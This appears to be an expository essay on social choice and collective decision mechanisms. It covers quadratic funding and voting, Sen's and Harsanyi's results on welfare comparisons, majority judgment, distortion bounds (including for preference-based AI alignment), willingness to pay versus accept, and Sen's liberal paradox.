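Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Weyl devised the formula to overcome the temptation to let others pay for things that everybody uses. Under the formula, a single gift of $100 produces $100 in funding, but a hundred gifts of $1 produce $10,000, of which $9,900 is subsidy.

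An extra dollar from person i raises the project's funding by Σ√cⱼ / √cᵢ dollars. A selfish donor keeps giving until that extra funding is worth exactly one dollar to them. At that point, one more dollar of funding is worth √cᵢ / Σ√cⱼ to person i. These values sum to 1 across everyone, so the last dollar of funding is worth one dollar to the group, and the funding level is efficient.

The proof requires donors to be selfish. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) shows that if donors also care about one another, the formula provides too much money, because a donor counts a friend's benefit when donating and the friend counts it again. When the fund is limited, the excess leaves less for other projects. In the paper's example, two people each benefit from one project, and a third person benefits by the same amount from another but has many friends who donate for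 that person's sake. As the number of friends grows, the second project takes almost the whole fund, even though it is less valuable.

Something similar happened at Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform that has used quadratic funding to support open-source software and other public goods. Each round usually had $50,000 to $200,000 in subsidies. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight non-employees who managed funding rounds, and six complained that the formula favoured popular or well-marketed projects, with one calling it a "popularity contest".

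Their solution rewards agreement between people in different groups. Ordinary quadratic funding adds √(cᵢcⱼ) to the subsidy for every ordered pair of different donors, so four donors who give $1 each attract $12. The new formula uses pairs of groups instead, and counts only donors who belong to one group of the pair and not the other. If the four donors form two separate groups of two, the subsidy falls to $4. If they all belong to one group and nobody else donates, it falls to zero. Fake accounts that all support the same projects lose much of their value for the same reason.

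The formula requires information about which donors belong to the same group, and Gitcoin had little. It treated people who gave to the same project as a group, weighting each person's membership by the share of their giving that went to that project. As one manager pointed out, this also penalizes donors who independently conclude that the same projects are good.

Gitcoin introduced the formula in late 2023 and let managers choose whether to use it. Of the next 38 rounds, 32 used it, alone or combined with the old one, and gave away about $4 million. All eight managers thought it distributed money better. Miller and colleagues simulated 25 donors in five groups, and the new formula produced higher welfare than ordinary quadratic funding at every level of sympathy they tried. Independent tests in other settings would be valuable, because Miller and colleagues designed the formula themselves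 and simulated only one project with no limit on subsidies.

Half of the managers worried that the change would discourage people from taking part. Under the old formula, a donor's small gift could attract a large subsidy, and projects had a strong reason to recruit supporters. The excitement this created had helped build Gitcoin's community, but the same feature of the formula let popular projects take so much of the money.

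## The view that richer information removes the problem

Quadratic voting and the pivot mechanism use prices to find out how much people care. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Amartya Sen took Arrow's theorem to show, more generally, that rankings alone contain too little information for a satisfactory social choice, so he asked what further information would make one possible.

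Inequality shows most clearly what rankings leave out. Suppose a proposal would take ten units from Ana and give eight to Ben. Ana opposes it and Ben supports it, whether Ana is rich and Ben poor or the other way round. A rule that uses only their rankings of the two outcomes cannot distinguish these cases. The Nobel Prize's *Press release* on Sen's 1998 award notes that the traditional theory therefore had nothing worthwhile to offer on inequality. In the published version of his prize lecture, Sen (1999) counted assessing inequality and poverty among the tasks of social choice theory.

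Sen replaced the individual rankings that Arrow used with numbers for each person's welfare under each option. A *social welfare functional* is a rule that turns these numbers into a collective ranking. The numbers can look more precise than they are, so Sen also specified which changes to them make no real difference, much as switching from centimetres to inches does not change a length. The collective ranking must stay the same after any such change.

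### Numbers without a common scale

Suppose each person's numbers measure how strongly that person prefers one option to another, but we cannot compare one person's numbers with another's. We may then multiply all of Ben's numbers by any positive constant, or add any constant to them, without changing Ana's or Chloe's.

Ben values A, B and C at 0, 10 and 4. As we saw earlier, halving these numbers makes A win instead of B. Yet the halved numbers describe the same preferences, because his gain from C to B is still 1.5 times his gain from A to C. Adding up the numbers is therefore not an acceptable rule.

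Sen proved in 1970 that no other rule is acceptable either, if it must also meet Arrow's conditions. IIA now requires that the collective ranking of A and B depend only on everyone's numbers for A and B. Ben's are 0 and 10. We can multiply and add to turn these into any other pair in which B is higher, such as 0 and 1 or 99 and 100, and the collective ranking has to be the same for all of them. It can therefore depend only on which option Ben prefers. The same is true for every person and every pair of options, so the numbers add no usable information to the rankings, and Arrow's proof still applies.

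Ben's numbers give the ratio between his two gains, which his ranking does not. But that ratio depends on all three options, and under IIA the choice between A and B cannot depend on how he rates C.

### What comparisons make possible

Suppose we can compare people's welfare on a common scale, and that Ana and Ben are comfortable whatever the group decides while Chloe is poor. Each of Ana's and Ben's numbers might then be 10 higher than before.

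| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 19 | 16 | 10 |
| Ben | 10 | 20 | 14 |
| Chloe | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 34 | 36 | 31 |
| Welfare of the worst-off person | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Total of the square roots | 9.8 | 8.5 | 9.5 |

The utilitarian rule adds up welfare and picks B. It needs only comparisons of gains and losses, so raising Ana's and Ben's numbers by 10 has not changed its ranking. The *maximin* rule, which follows John Rawls's concern for the worst off, picks C. It needs only comparisons of levels. We could stretch or squeeze the whole scale in any way that kept the numbers in order, and Chloe would still be worst off. (Rawls applied the idea to basic goods such as income rather than to welfare, and broke ties by looking at the second-worst-off person, then the third.)

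The last row is a *prioritarian* rule, under which a gain counts for more if it goes to someone with less. It picks A. It needs the most information because its answer also depends on where the scale's zero is. A much cruder rule counts the people below a poverty line and needs only a line that means the same for everyone.

All of these rules meet Arrow's conditions, restated for welfare numbers, although the poverty count needs one fixed person to break ties. Sen's diagnosis is therefore mathematically correct, but it leaves too many acceptable rules to choose from. Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers narrowed the choice in 1978. They assumed that levels and gains of welfare can both be compared between people, and added conditions such as ignoring anyone who is indifferent among all the options, and not always favouring the person who will be best off whichever option is chosen. Only two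 kinds of rule then remain, the utilitarian sum and Rawls's rule with its tie-breaks, and choosing between them is an ethical question.

This approach also requires a way to compare different people's welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such comparisons are hardest if welfare means pleasure, which each person can observe directly only in themselves, and easier if it means resources or what people are able to do.

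### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that attitudes to risk lead to the utilitarian sum. Suppose Ana's choices between lotteries are consistent enough to give each outcome a number, her *von Neumann-Morgenstern utility*, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. In the formal version, which Pivato sets out in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, every individual has preferences of this kind. Harsanyi assumed that society does too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. His *aggregation theorem* is that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

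To see why, describe each lottery by listing the expected utility it gives to Ana, Ben and Chloe. If two lotteries have the same list, everyone is indifferent between them, so society is too. Society's utility therefore depends only on the list. Now toss a coin to decide between two lotteries. Each person's expected utility is the average of what the two lotteries would give them, and society's is the average of its own two values. If *f* turns a list into society's utility, then for any lists *u* and *v*

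f(½u + ½v) = ½f(u) + ½f(v),

and a similar equation holds for a biased coin. Only a weighted sum plus a constant satisfies all these equations.

The theorem rules out any preference for equality in these utilities. Suppose one option gives Ana 10 and Ben 0, a second does the reverse, and a third gives them 5 each. A coin toss between the first two gives each of them an expected utility of 5, the same as the third option. Society must therefore be indifferent between the toss and the third option, even though only the third guarantees an equal outcome.

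Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. If we double Ben's utilities and halve his weight, the collective ranking stays the same, so we still need another basis for comparing his utilities with the others'.

Sen had a deeper objection, which John Broome calls "the standard objection", according to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Suppose three outcomes give Ana 0, 25 and 100 units of well-being. If she is cautious, she might be indifferent between 25 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 100. Her von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities are then 0, 5 and 10, the square roots of her well-being. If everyone is like Ana and has equal weight, Harsanyi's sum is the prioritarian rule in the table, which picked A, rather than the utilitarian rule, which picked B. *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark 2005) traces the objection to the claim that von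 Neumann-Morgenstern theory is ordinal, while utilitarianism needs cardinal utility.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi by denying that "well-being" has a precise quantitative meaning of its own. If nothing else determines whether Ana's middle outcome is a quarter or half of the way up, her choices under risk are a reasonable way to decide. This defence is persuasive only to the extent that we have no other way to judge how much better one outcome is than another.

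### Comparing people by convention

A group could also adopt a common scale without claiming that it measures anything. The simplest method gives each person's favourite option a score of 1 and their least favourite 0, scores the others proportionally in between, and adds up each option's scores. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens showed in 1999 that, when people have preferences over lotteries, weakened versions of Arrow's conditions single out this rule, which they called *relative utilitarianism*.

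In the running example, B scores 0.67 for Ana, C scores 0.4 for Ben and A scores 0.71 for Chloe. The totals are 1.71 for A, 1.67 for B and 1.4 for C. Halving Ben's original numbers no longer has any effect.

The rule escapes Sen's theorem by violating IIA. Suppose someone proposes a fourth option, D, which is worth −9 to Ana and nothing to Ben or Chloe. Nobody would choose it, but it widens the range of Ana's scale, so B now scores 0.83 for her and C scores 0.5. The totals become 1.71 for A, 1.83 for B and 1.9 for C, which reverses the ranking and gives an opponent of A good reason to propose D.

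The choice of convention matters too. If we instead scale each person's original numbers to add up to 1, B wins with 1.11, ahead of A with 1.02 and C with 0.87. Both conventions give someone with little at stake the same influence as someone whose livelihood depends on the result. This is fair in the way that one person, one vote is fair, but it does not measure welfare.

### Grades instead of rankings

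Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki argued in 2007 that a group can avoid Arrow's impossibility without any cardinal information, by asking people to grade the options. Ana, Ben and Chloe might give these grades:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Excellent | Good | Terrible |
| Ben | Terrible | Excellent | Acceptable |
| Chloe | Acceptable | Terrible | Good |
| Median | Acceptable | Good | Acceptable |

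If the group ranks options by their median grade, B comes first. Balinski and Laraki's method, *majority judgment*, also breaks ties. It repeatedly removes one median grade from each tied option and compares the medians of the remaining grades until they differ. When an option has two middle grades, the method uses the lower one. Here it puts A above C because A's best grade is higher.

With an odd number of people, median grading meets Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. Grades come in a fixed order, so the result is always a ranking. The median for A depends only on people's grades for A, so other options cannot affect how A compares with B. If everyone gives A a higher grade than B, more than half grade A above B's median, so A's median is higher. No single person can always impose their preference.

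The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves the last point with a profile in which everyone else overrules one person. In other profiles, though, a lone dissenter can prevail, which may be alarming in an election. Suppose 50 of 101 voters grade A excellent and B good, another 50 grade A poor and B terrible, and the last voter grades A acceptable and B good. A's median grade is acceptable and B's is good, so B wins although 100 voters prefer A.

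Median grading also assumes that people use grades in the same way. Balinski and Laraki insist on a "common language" of grades but do not define it precisely. Suppose Ana has the same opinions as before but grades more severely, rating A acceptable, B poor and C terrible. B's median falls to poor, and B drops from first place to last. Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if people's thresholds for each grade can differ widely, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies. Allowing each person's numbers to be rescaled freely had the same effect on utilities.

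How serious this problem is depends on the voters. Wine judges who have trained together probably mean much the same by "good", while supporters of rival parties may not. Arrow came to think grading was a real alternative. In a 2012 interview, he described ballots that sort candidates into a few classes from very good to bad, and said this "changes the nature of voting".

Grading does not prevent strategic voting, because Gibbard's theorem covers every kind of ballot. If Ana grades B terrible instead of good, B's median falls to terrible and A wins after the tie-break. The median limits exaggeration, since Chloe cannot lower B's median any further and Ben cannot raise it. Honesty would always be best if people cared only about bringing each option's final grade as close as possible to their own, for the same reason as with single-peaked preferences, but most voters care more about who wins.

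### How much welfare rankings can lose

If comparable utilities exist but the group collects only rankings, it may lose welfare. *Distortion* measures this loss as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable total welfare to the total welfare a rule achieves using only the rankings. A distortion of 1 would mean that no welfare is ever lost.

Suppose each person's utilities add up to 1, and the group knows only that Ana ranks the options A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A and Chloe ranks them C, A, B. If the group picks A, the worst case is that Ana values all three options at about 1/3, Ben values B and C at about 1/2 each, and Chloe values C at about 1. A is then worth about 1/3 in total and C about 11/6, 5.5 times as much. By symmetry, the worst case is equally bad for B and C. Choosing at random with equal chances gives an average total of 1, and no option can be worth more than 11/6, so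 the worst-case ratio falls to about 1.8. These are worst cases, and with the actual numbers above, A produces 91% of the welfare that B does.

With more options, the possible loss grows quickly. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, give a short argument bounding the distortion of plurality voting. With n voters and m options, the winner has at least n/m first places. Each of those voters values the winner at 1/m or more, since it is their favourite and their utilities add up to 1. The winner's total utility is therefore at least n/m², while no option's total can exceed n, so the distortion is at most m².

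No rule that always names a single winner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Suppose half the voters rank an option y second, the other half rank z second, and the first places are spread evenly over the remaining m − 2 options. If the rule picks y or z, that option may be worth nothing to anybody. If it picks one of the others, its few supporters may value every option equally, at 1/m, while about half of all voters value y at 1/2. Then y is worth roughly m²/4 times as much as the winner.

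The Borda count, which Maskin's conditions single out, does much worse than plurality by this measure. Its distortion has no upper limit, because it can elect an option that everyone ranks second and nobody values at all.

Lotteries reduce the loss considerably. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, found the first rule whose distortion grows only in proportion to √m, the best possible rate. They obtained the same rate when each person's utilities range from 0 to 1 instead of adding up to 1.

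Requiring strategy-proofness increases distortion surprisingly little here. The *harmonic rule* of Craig Boutilier and colleagues picks an option uniformly at random half of the time. Otherwise, it gives each option a chance proportional to a score, in which a first place counts 1, a second place 1/2, a third place 1/3 and so on. It is strategy-proof, and its distortion grows in proportion to at most √(m log m), which no strategy-proof rule can improve on when utilities add up to 1. Unlike random dictatorship, it gives up unanimity, so an option may lose even if everyone ranks it first, which few electorates would accept.

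Asking voters for a few numbers helps too. Ebadian and colleagues cite a proof that distortion stays below a constant, however many options there are, if each voter answers a modest number of questions about their utilities. That number grows only with the square of log m. Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, shows how knowing the average welfare of the status quo can change a decision between two options. Suppose welfare runs from 0 to 1, everyone has 0.7 under the status quo, and 60% vote for a reform. The reform's average welfare could be anywhere between 0.42 and 0.88, so we can't tell which option is better. To minimize the largest possible welfare loss from a wrong choice, Manski would adopt a reform only if its share of the vote exceeds the average welfare of the status quo. This reform fails with 60% of the vote, but it would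 pass with 40% if the status quo were worth only 0.3.

Even inconsistent voting can convey how much people care. If people who strongly prefer A almost always vote for it, while people who barely prefer it often vote for something else, A's share of the vote depends partly on how strongly they prefer it. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves that, under a standard model of such voting, plurality's distortion has a limit that does not depend on the number of options.

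The same model applies to language models, which developers train on many people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits one scoring system to everybody's choices. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, cite earlier work showing that such training implicitly acts as a Borda count. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, expressed the possible distortion in terms of β, which rises as people more reliably choose the answer they prefer. With one comparison per person, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2 when β is large. Nash learning, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average, achieves this bound. The usual method's distortion is at least about β, and it can grow exponentially with β when the trained model has to stay close to the original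 one. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extended the optimal bound to many overlapping groups of users at once. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, their method's average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

### When the options have a location

The bounds are much better if voters and options are points in a space and each voter's loss is their distance from the winner, as with the well that Ana, Ben and Chloe wanted close to home. Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, explains that utilities then need no normalising, because the shared space puts everyone's losses on one scale. This assumes that an extra metre is equally bad for everybody, which is a strong interpersonal comparison.

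Suppose Ana prefers A, Ben prefers B, and the group picks A. Ben might live at B while Ana lives halfway between A and B. If A and B are 2 kilometres apart, the total distance is 3 kilometres to A but 1 to B. So no rule that picks a winner without using chance can guarantee a distortion below 3. A coin toss has an expected total of 2 kilometres, which gives a ratio of 2.

Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah proved in 2020 that a distortion of 3 is always achievable. Fatih Erdem Kizilkaya and David Kempe later achieved it with a simpler rule, *Plurality Veto*. Each option starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. Voters then take turns removing a point from the option they like least among those that still have points, and the last option to lose all its points wins. If Ana goes first, she removes C's point, Ben removes A's, and B wins.

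The proof pairs each voter v with the voter u whose first-place point v removed. Let t be u's favourite, w the winner and o the best option. When v removed the point from t, the winner still had points, so v likes w at least as much as t. Writing d for distance,

d(v, w) ≤ d(v, t) ≤ d(v, o) + d(o, u) + d(u, t) ≤ d(v, o) + 2d(u, o).

The last step holds because u is at least as close to t as to o. Every voter appears once as v and once as u, so summing over the pairs shows that the total distance to w is at most three times the total distance to o.

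For lotteries, researchers closed most of the remaining gap in 2026. Random dictatorship guarantees a distortion of at most 3 − 2/n with n voters, which is close to 3 in a large electorate. The first rule to stay clearly below 3 reached 2.753. Two independent papers lowered this to 2.5 in August 2026, and Shah reached 2.1441 the same month. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) lowered it to 2.1248 in September. No rule can do better than 2.1126, so any further improvement can be at most about 0.012.

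The newest rules build on *stable lotteries*. In the simplest version, the group chooses its probabilities so that, for any challenger, a random voter prefers it to both of two options drawn from the lottery at most a third of the time. Picking the winner with a single draw from this lottery gives a distortion of 7/3. Shah and Cai et al. improved the bound by varying how many options face the challenger, or how much each comparison counts. Shah obtained every proof with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Cai et al. credit that model and GPT-6 Astra with the main ideas of their analysis.

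A lottery over many candidates is hard to explain to voters and may elect someone whom most of them find unacceptable. In *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026) proved that a lottery between just two well-chosen candidates always achieves metric distortion below 3. Their general improvement is extremely small, but if half the voters rank one candidate first, the bound falls to 7/3. Whether a fair coin toss between two candidates could always achieve distortion below 3 is still open.

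The two ways of measuring utility can favour different rules. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) proves that no rule that picks a single winner can achieve both the optimal guarantee of 3 for distances and the optimal growth rate of m² for utilities that add up to 1. A modified Plurality Veto, which first excludes options with very few first-place votes, achieves the m² rate, but its guarantee for distances is no better than 9. A group that wants the best possible guarantee must therefore first decide whether its members all have equally much at stake or whether some are further from every option.

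## Can money or credits measure how much a value matters?

Suppose Ben's income halves, and so do the amounts he would pay for B and C. As we saw earlier, the winner then changes from B to A, although nobody cares any more or less about how the group uses the land. Anyone who wants the group to choose the option with the highest total has to explain why Ben's income should affect the choice.

### What a unit of money is worth

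The amount people will pay for an option depends on how much it matters to them and how much they would miss the money. If an option adds u to Ben's welfare and one more unit of money adds b, he will pay about u/b for it. Poor people spend an extra unit on necessities and rich people spend it on luxuries, so b falls as income rises. When a decision matters equally to two people, the richer one will therefore offer more.

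Multiplying each person's offers by their b would correct for this. Economists often assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, which makes b inversely proportional to income. Halving Ben's income then doubles his b and halves his offers, and a weight of two restores them to 10 and 4. Under this assumption, the group could ask what share of their income people would give up. *Voting Squared* suggests a similar fallback, in which voters pay a quadratic share of their income instead of a sum in dollars.

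The British Treasury's guidance on public spending assumes that b is inversely proportional to income to the power 1.3, which would give someone with half another person's income about 2.5 times the weight. The exponent comes from a 2008 study by Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell, which compared people's incomes with how happy they said they were. To turn those answers into weights, we have to assume that a step on the happiness scale means the same for rich and poor, which is the kind of interpersonal comparison that Arrow rejected.

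The weights matter most when rich and poor disagree. If opinions and their strength are spread the same way in both groups, the same option has the higher money total with or without weights. But suppose 20 rich residents of a town oppose a proposal and 80 poor residents support it. A unit of money is worth four times as much to a poor resident as to a rich one, and the proposal would reduce each rich resident's welfare by one unit.

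| Welfare gain to each poor resident | Better for total welfare | Majority vote | Unweighted money total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Reject | Adopt | Reject |
| Between 0.25 and 1 | Adopt | Adopt | Reject |
| Above 1 | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |

Majority rule fails in the first row and money in the second. Which fails more often depends on how many issues divide people by wealth and how strongly each side feels. We could largely find out by surveying people about their wealth, their opinions and how strongly they hold them, on the questions likely to reach a ballot. *Voting Squared* argues that the rich are often on both sides, as they are on climate change, but it also cites research by Benjamin Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright in which the wealthiest Americans tended to agree with one another.

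### Is money worse than what we have?

Defenders of using money reply that wealth already buys political influence, through lobbying and campaign spending, and that quadratic prices would limit that influence. *Voting Squared* uses the example of Silvio Berlusconi, the billionaire who became prime minister of Italy. With €2.5 billion, roughly half his fortune, he could have bought 50,000 votes, or less than 0.2% of those cast in a general election.

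That is a good answer to the fear that one billionaire could buy an election, but it does not help the poor residents in the table. Someone willing to pay four times as much still buys four times as many votes, even though squaring makes those votes cost 16 times as much in total.

The defenders also point out that the payments go back to the voters, so the rich would in effect pay the poor for their extra influence. In an example from *Voting Squared*, each person in one group gains 1,600 from a project, while each person in a second group loses 800 and each person in a third loses 400. The supporters win by eight votes to six. After payments and refunds, each person in the second group gets back 12 more than they paid, and each person in the third gets back 24 more, which hardly reduces their losses. Individual payments approach zero as the number of voters grows, so the refund cannot do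 much to compensate the poor in national votes, where the theory works best.

Another worry is that the rich would vote to take money from the poor. *Voting Squared* considers a plan to take $1 from everyone in the poorer half of the population and give $50 to everyone in the top 1%. There are 50 losers for each winner, so the two sides have the same total at stake and would buy the same number of votes under quadratic voting. Any administrative cost would then tip the result against the plan. But a transfer from rich to poor would fail for the same reason, unless enough people care about inequality to pay for reducing it. Whether that is a merit depends on whether one thinks a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, which total dollars don't measure.

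Some critics would object to using money even if it always led to the better option. *Impartiality and Democracy* separates the complaint that vote trading puts the poor at a further disadvantage from the complaint that selling a vote is wrong in itself. A related argument is that citizens are entitled to an equal opportunity to influence public decisions, just as joint owners of a field are entitled to an equal say in its use. Under majority rule, Ben's vote would count as much after his pay cut as before. Evidence that money produces better decisions cannot refute this argument, but it could show how much welfare a society gives up by accepting it.

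### What equal credits measure

Giving everyone the same number of credits removes the effect of wealth. Lalley and Weyl now describe quadratic voting in terms of "voice credits". In *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024), Georgescu, Fox and colleagues define a version for a single election with several options. Each voter can cast votes for or against every option, and the squares of the number of votes on each option must add up to no more than the voter's credits.

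Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each have 100 credits, can buy fractions of votes, and think every pair of options is equally likely to be in a close race. Each then does best by casting votes on each option in proportion to how far its value to them is above or below their average across all the options.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6.2 | 1.5 | −7.7 |
| Ben | −6.6 | 7.5 | −0.9 |
| Chloe | 2.0 | −7.8 | 5.9 |
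| Total | 1.6 | 1.2 | −2.8 |

A wins narrowly whether or not Ben has lost half his income, because halving all his money values leaves their proportions the same. If his original offers were high only because he was twice as rich as the others, using credits corrects the mistake. But if all three have the same income and Ben cares more, B is the better option and using credits gives the wrong result. Ben's ballot is identical in both cases, so to tell them apart the group would need to know the members' incomes and agree on how much an extra unit of money is worth at each income level.

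Credits therefore measure a person's priorities only relative to each other, and do so imperfectly. Georgescu and colleagues prove that a voter can sometimes get a better outcome by giving more votes to another option than to their favourite.

Money exaggerates the wishes of the rich, while credits hide the difference between someone with a lot at stake and someone with very little. Money's distortion should matter more when incomes are more unequal. *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (Kovalchuk, Rodinko and colleagues, 2025) reports that Bharat Chandar and Weyl reached a similar conclusion in 2019. Their results suggested that in highly unequal societies, majority voting or quadratic voting with artificial credits may be more efficient than quadratic voting with money. This is a notable concession from Weyl, who invented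 quadratic voting, but it does not establish how unequal a society has to be.

### Paying for a right and selling it

*Voting Squared* applies willingness to pay to a dispute about values, California's 2008 vote to ban same-sex marriage, which passed by 52% to 48%. Posner and Weyl assumed that a same-sex couple would pay $100,000 for the right to marry, partly because an average wedding costs $25,000, and that a single gay or lesbian person would pay $20,000 to keep the option. Together, these amounts come to about $57 billion. To exceed that total, the ban's roughly three million surplus supporters would have had to be willing to pay more than $18,750 each, nearly a third of the median household income. Posner and Weyl found this hard to believe and concluded that the ban was a tyranny of the majority.

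The calculation shows how a minority could win under quadratic voting, but the minority's safety depends on how much money it has. *Voting Squared* admits that the ban would still have passed if the gay population had been too small or too poor, but argues that courts and legislatures also protect rights only when those rights have enough political support. That is a reasonable comparison of institutions, but it does not show that people's right to marry is worth less when they have less money.

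Posner and Weyl also had to choose which sum to estimate. Same-sex couples had been able to marry in California for several months before the vote, so one could ask how much they would have demanded to give up the right, instead of how much they would have paid for it. Economists call the amount demanded *willingness to accept*. It has no upper limit, whereas people can pay only what they have or can borrow.

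People demand more to give up a good than they would pay to get it, even when the good is trivial. In an experiment that Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler reported in 1990, people who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while people without one would pay a median of $2.87. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed many such studies in 2002 and found that the ratio of selling price to buying price averaged about seven, and was largest for goods that people do not normally buy.

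A gap of this kind can make the best option depend on where the group starts. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe would each demand twice as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. If A is already in place, Ben will offer 10 to change to B, but Ana and Chloe want 6 and 10 to agree, so A stays. If B is in place, Ana and Chloe will offer 3 and 5 to change to A, but Ben wants 20, so B stays.

How much this matters depends on what causes the gap. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler found in 2005 that it disappeared for mugs when participants had training and practice, which suggests that some of it is confusion. But Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that even perfectly rational people can have a very large gap if nothing they could buy would replace what they lose. Losing the right to marry seems closer to that case. Further experiments with practice could show how much of the gap is a mistake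 for different kinds of goods. Where it is not a mistake, the group has to decide who is entitled to what before it can add up people's valuations.

### Values that people will not sell

Some people refuse to trade certain values for anything else, especially money. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca call these *protected values*. If Chloe's parents are buried on the shared land, she may regard building there as wrong at any price. The pivot mechanism would record only what she can afford to pay to prevent it. But if a group accepted claims of infinite value, everyone would have a reason to make them.

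The best-known evidence that money can be the wrong instrument comes from Switzerland. Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their area, then asked again with an offer of compensation. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that the offer reduced support from 50.8% to 24.6% among 305 residents, and from 41.0% to 27.4% in a second survey of 206. The size of the offer made no difference.

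If the payment had just been too small, support should have stayed the same or risen a little. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee attribute the drop to *motivation crowding*, in which payment drives out civic duty. Someone willing to accept the site as their share of a national burden may not want to do it for cash. But these were survey answers, and a household facing a real offer might respond differently.

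Other studies do not show the same fall. *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues, 1990) reports a survey of 1,001 residents of the state, which found that yearly payments did not significantly reduce opposition. People's answers depended more on the risk they saw to future generations and on whether they trusted the Department of Energy to run the site safely. *Nuclear Waste in My Backyard* (Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, 2024) used a randomized choice experiment and concluded that payments combined with a local referendum might overcome local opposition. An earlier version of that paper found that payments reduced free riding, in which people accept the benefits of nuclear power but not its waste.

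*Motivation Crowding Theory* (Frey and Jegen, 2000) also reports evidence that payments weaken people's own motives in some conditions and strengthen them in others. A useful experiment would vary separately whether a community gets money and whether it gets a vote, while telling everyone the same thing about the risk. If support rose only when residents could refuse, the Swiss result would count against paying people for a decision somebody else has made much more than against compensation in general.

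Some refusals to trade are less absolute than they sound. Baron and Sarah Leshner found in 2000 that people would often give up a protected value when the harm to it was small or unlikely enough. But in more serious disputes, offering money can backfire. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues reported in 2007 that adding material benefits to a proposed compromise increased anger and support for violence among Israelis and Palestinians who regarded the issue as sacred. A symbolic concession by the other side, such as an apology, reduced both, but a mechanism that can only offer payments cannot make one.

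### Values about how other people live

Most Californians who voted for the marriage ban were voting about other people's marriages. Whether such values should count at all is a separate question from how to measure them. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the first question leads to another impossibility theorem.

His example has two men and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which Prude reads, Lewd reads, or nobody reads. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he enjoys the thought of Prude's discomfort, and his second choice is to read it himself. Suppose each man gets to decide between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, and the group also respects any preference that both men share.

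| Choice | The group must prefer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prude reads, or nobody does | Nobody reads | This is Prude's own business |
| Lewd reads, or nobody does | Lewd reads | This is Lewd's own business |
| Prude reads, or Lewd does | Prude reads | Both men prefer it |

These three preferences form a circle, so every option loses to another. Sen's *liberal paradox* is that no rule can handle every profile, respect unanimous preferences and give even two people control over one personal choice each. Unlike Arrow's theorem, it holds even if the rule only has to pick a best option rather than produce a complete collective ranking, because a circle leaves no best option. Knowing how strongly people hold their preferences does not resolve the paradox, because the right to choose one's own reading is meant to hold however much someone else minds.

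An obvious reply is that the men could trade. Suppose Prude would lose 4 by reading the book and 10 if Lewd read it, while Lewd would gain 6 by reading it and 10 if Prude did. If each does as he likes, Lewd reads it. If they agree that Prude will read it instead, Prude is better off by 6 and Lewd by 4. Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to waive their rights in cases like this. Both men then keep their rights and reach the outcome they both prefer.

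But the agreement is hard to keep, because Prude would rather not read the book once Lewd has given it up, and Lewd would like to read it whatever Prude does. Somebody would have to check what each man reads at home, and Sen objected that enforcing such a contract would itself threaten liberty. He also doubted that the men would necessarily want it. Prude may wish that Lewd would not read the book but still think that Lewd's reading is none of his business, and so have no reason to bargain over it.

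Trade also concerns a different question from the one Sen asked, namely what may happen once people have rights. Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that rights work this way, by removing some matters from collective choice altogether. On that view, there is no paradox if Lewd reads the book and the two men never make a deal. A group may then end up with one outcome when everyone in it prefers another, but anyone who thinks Prude's and Lewd's wishes about each other deserve no weight will readily accept that.

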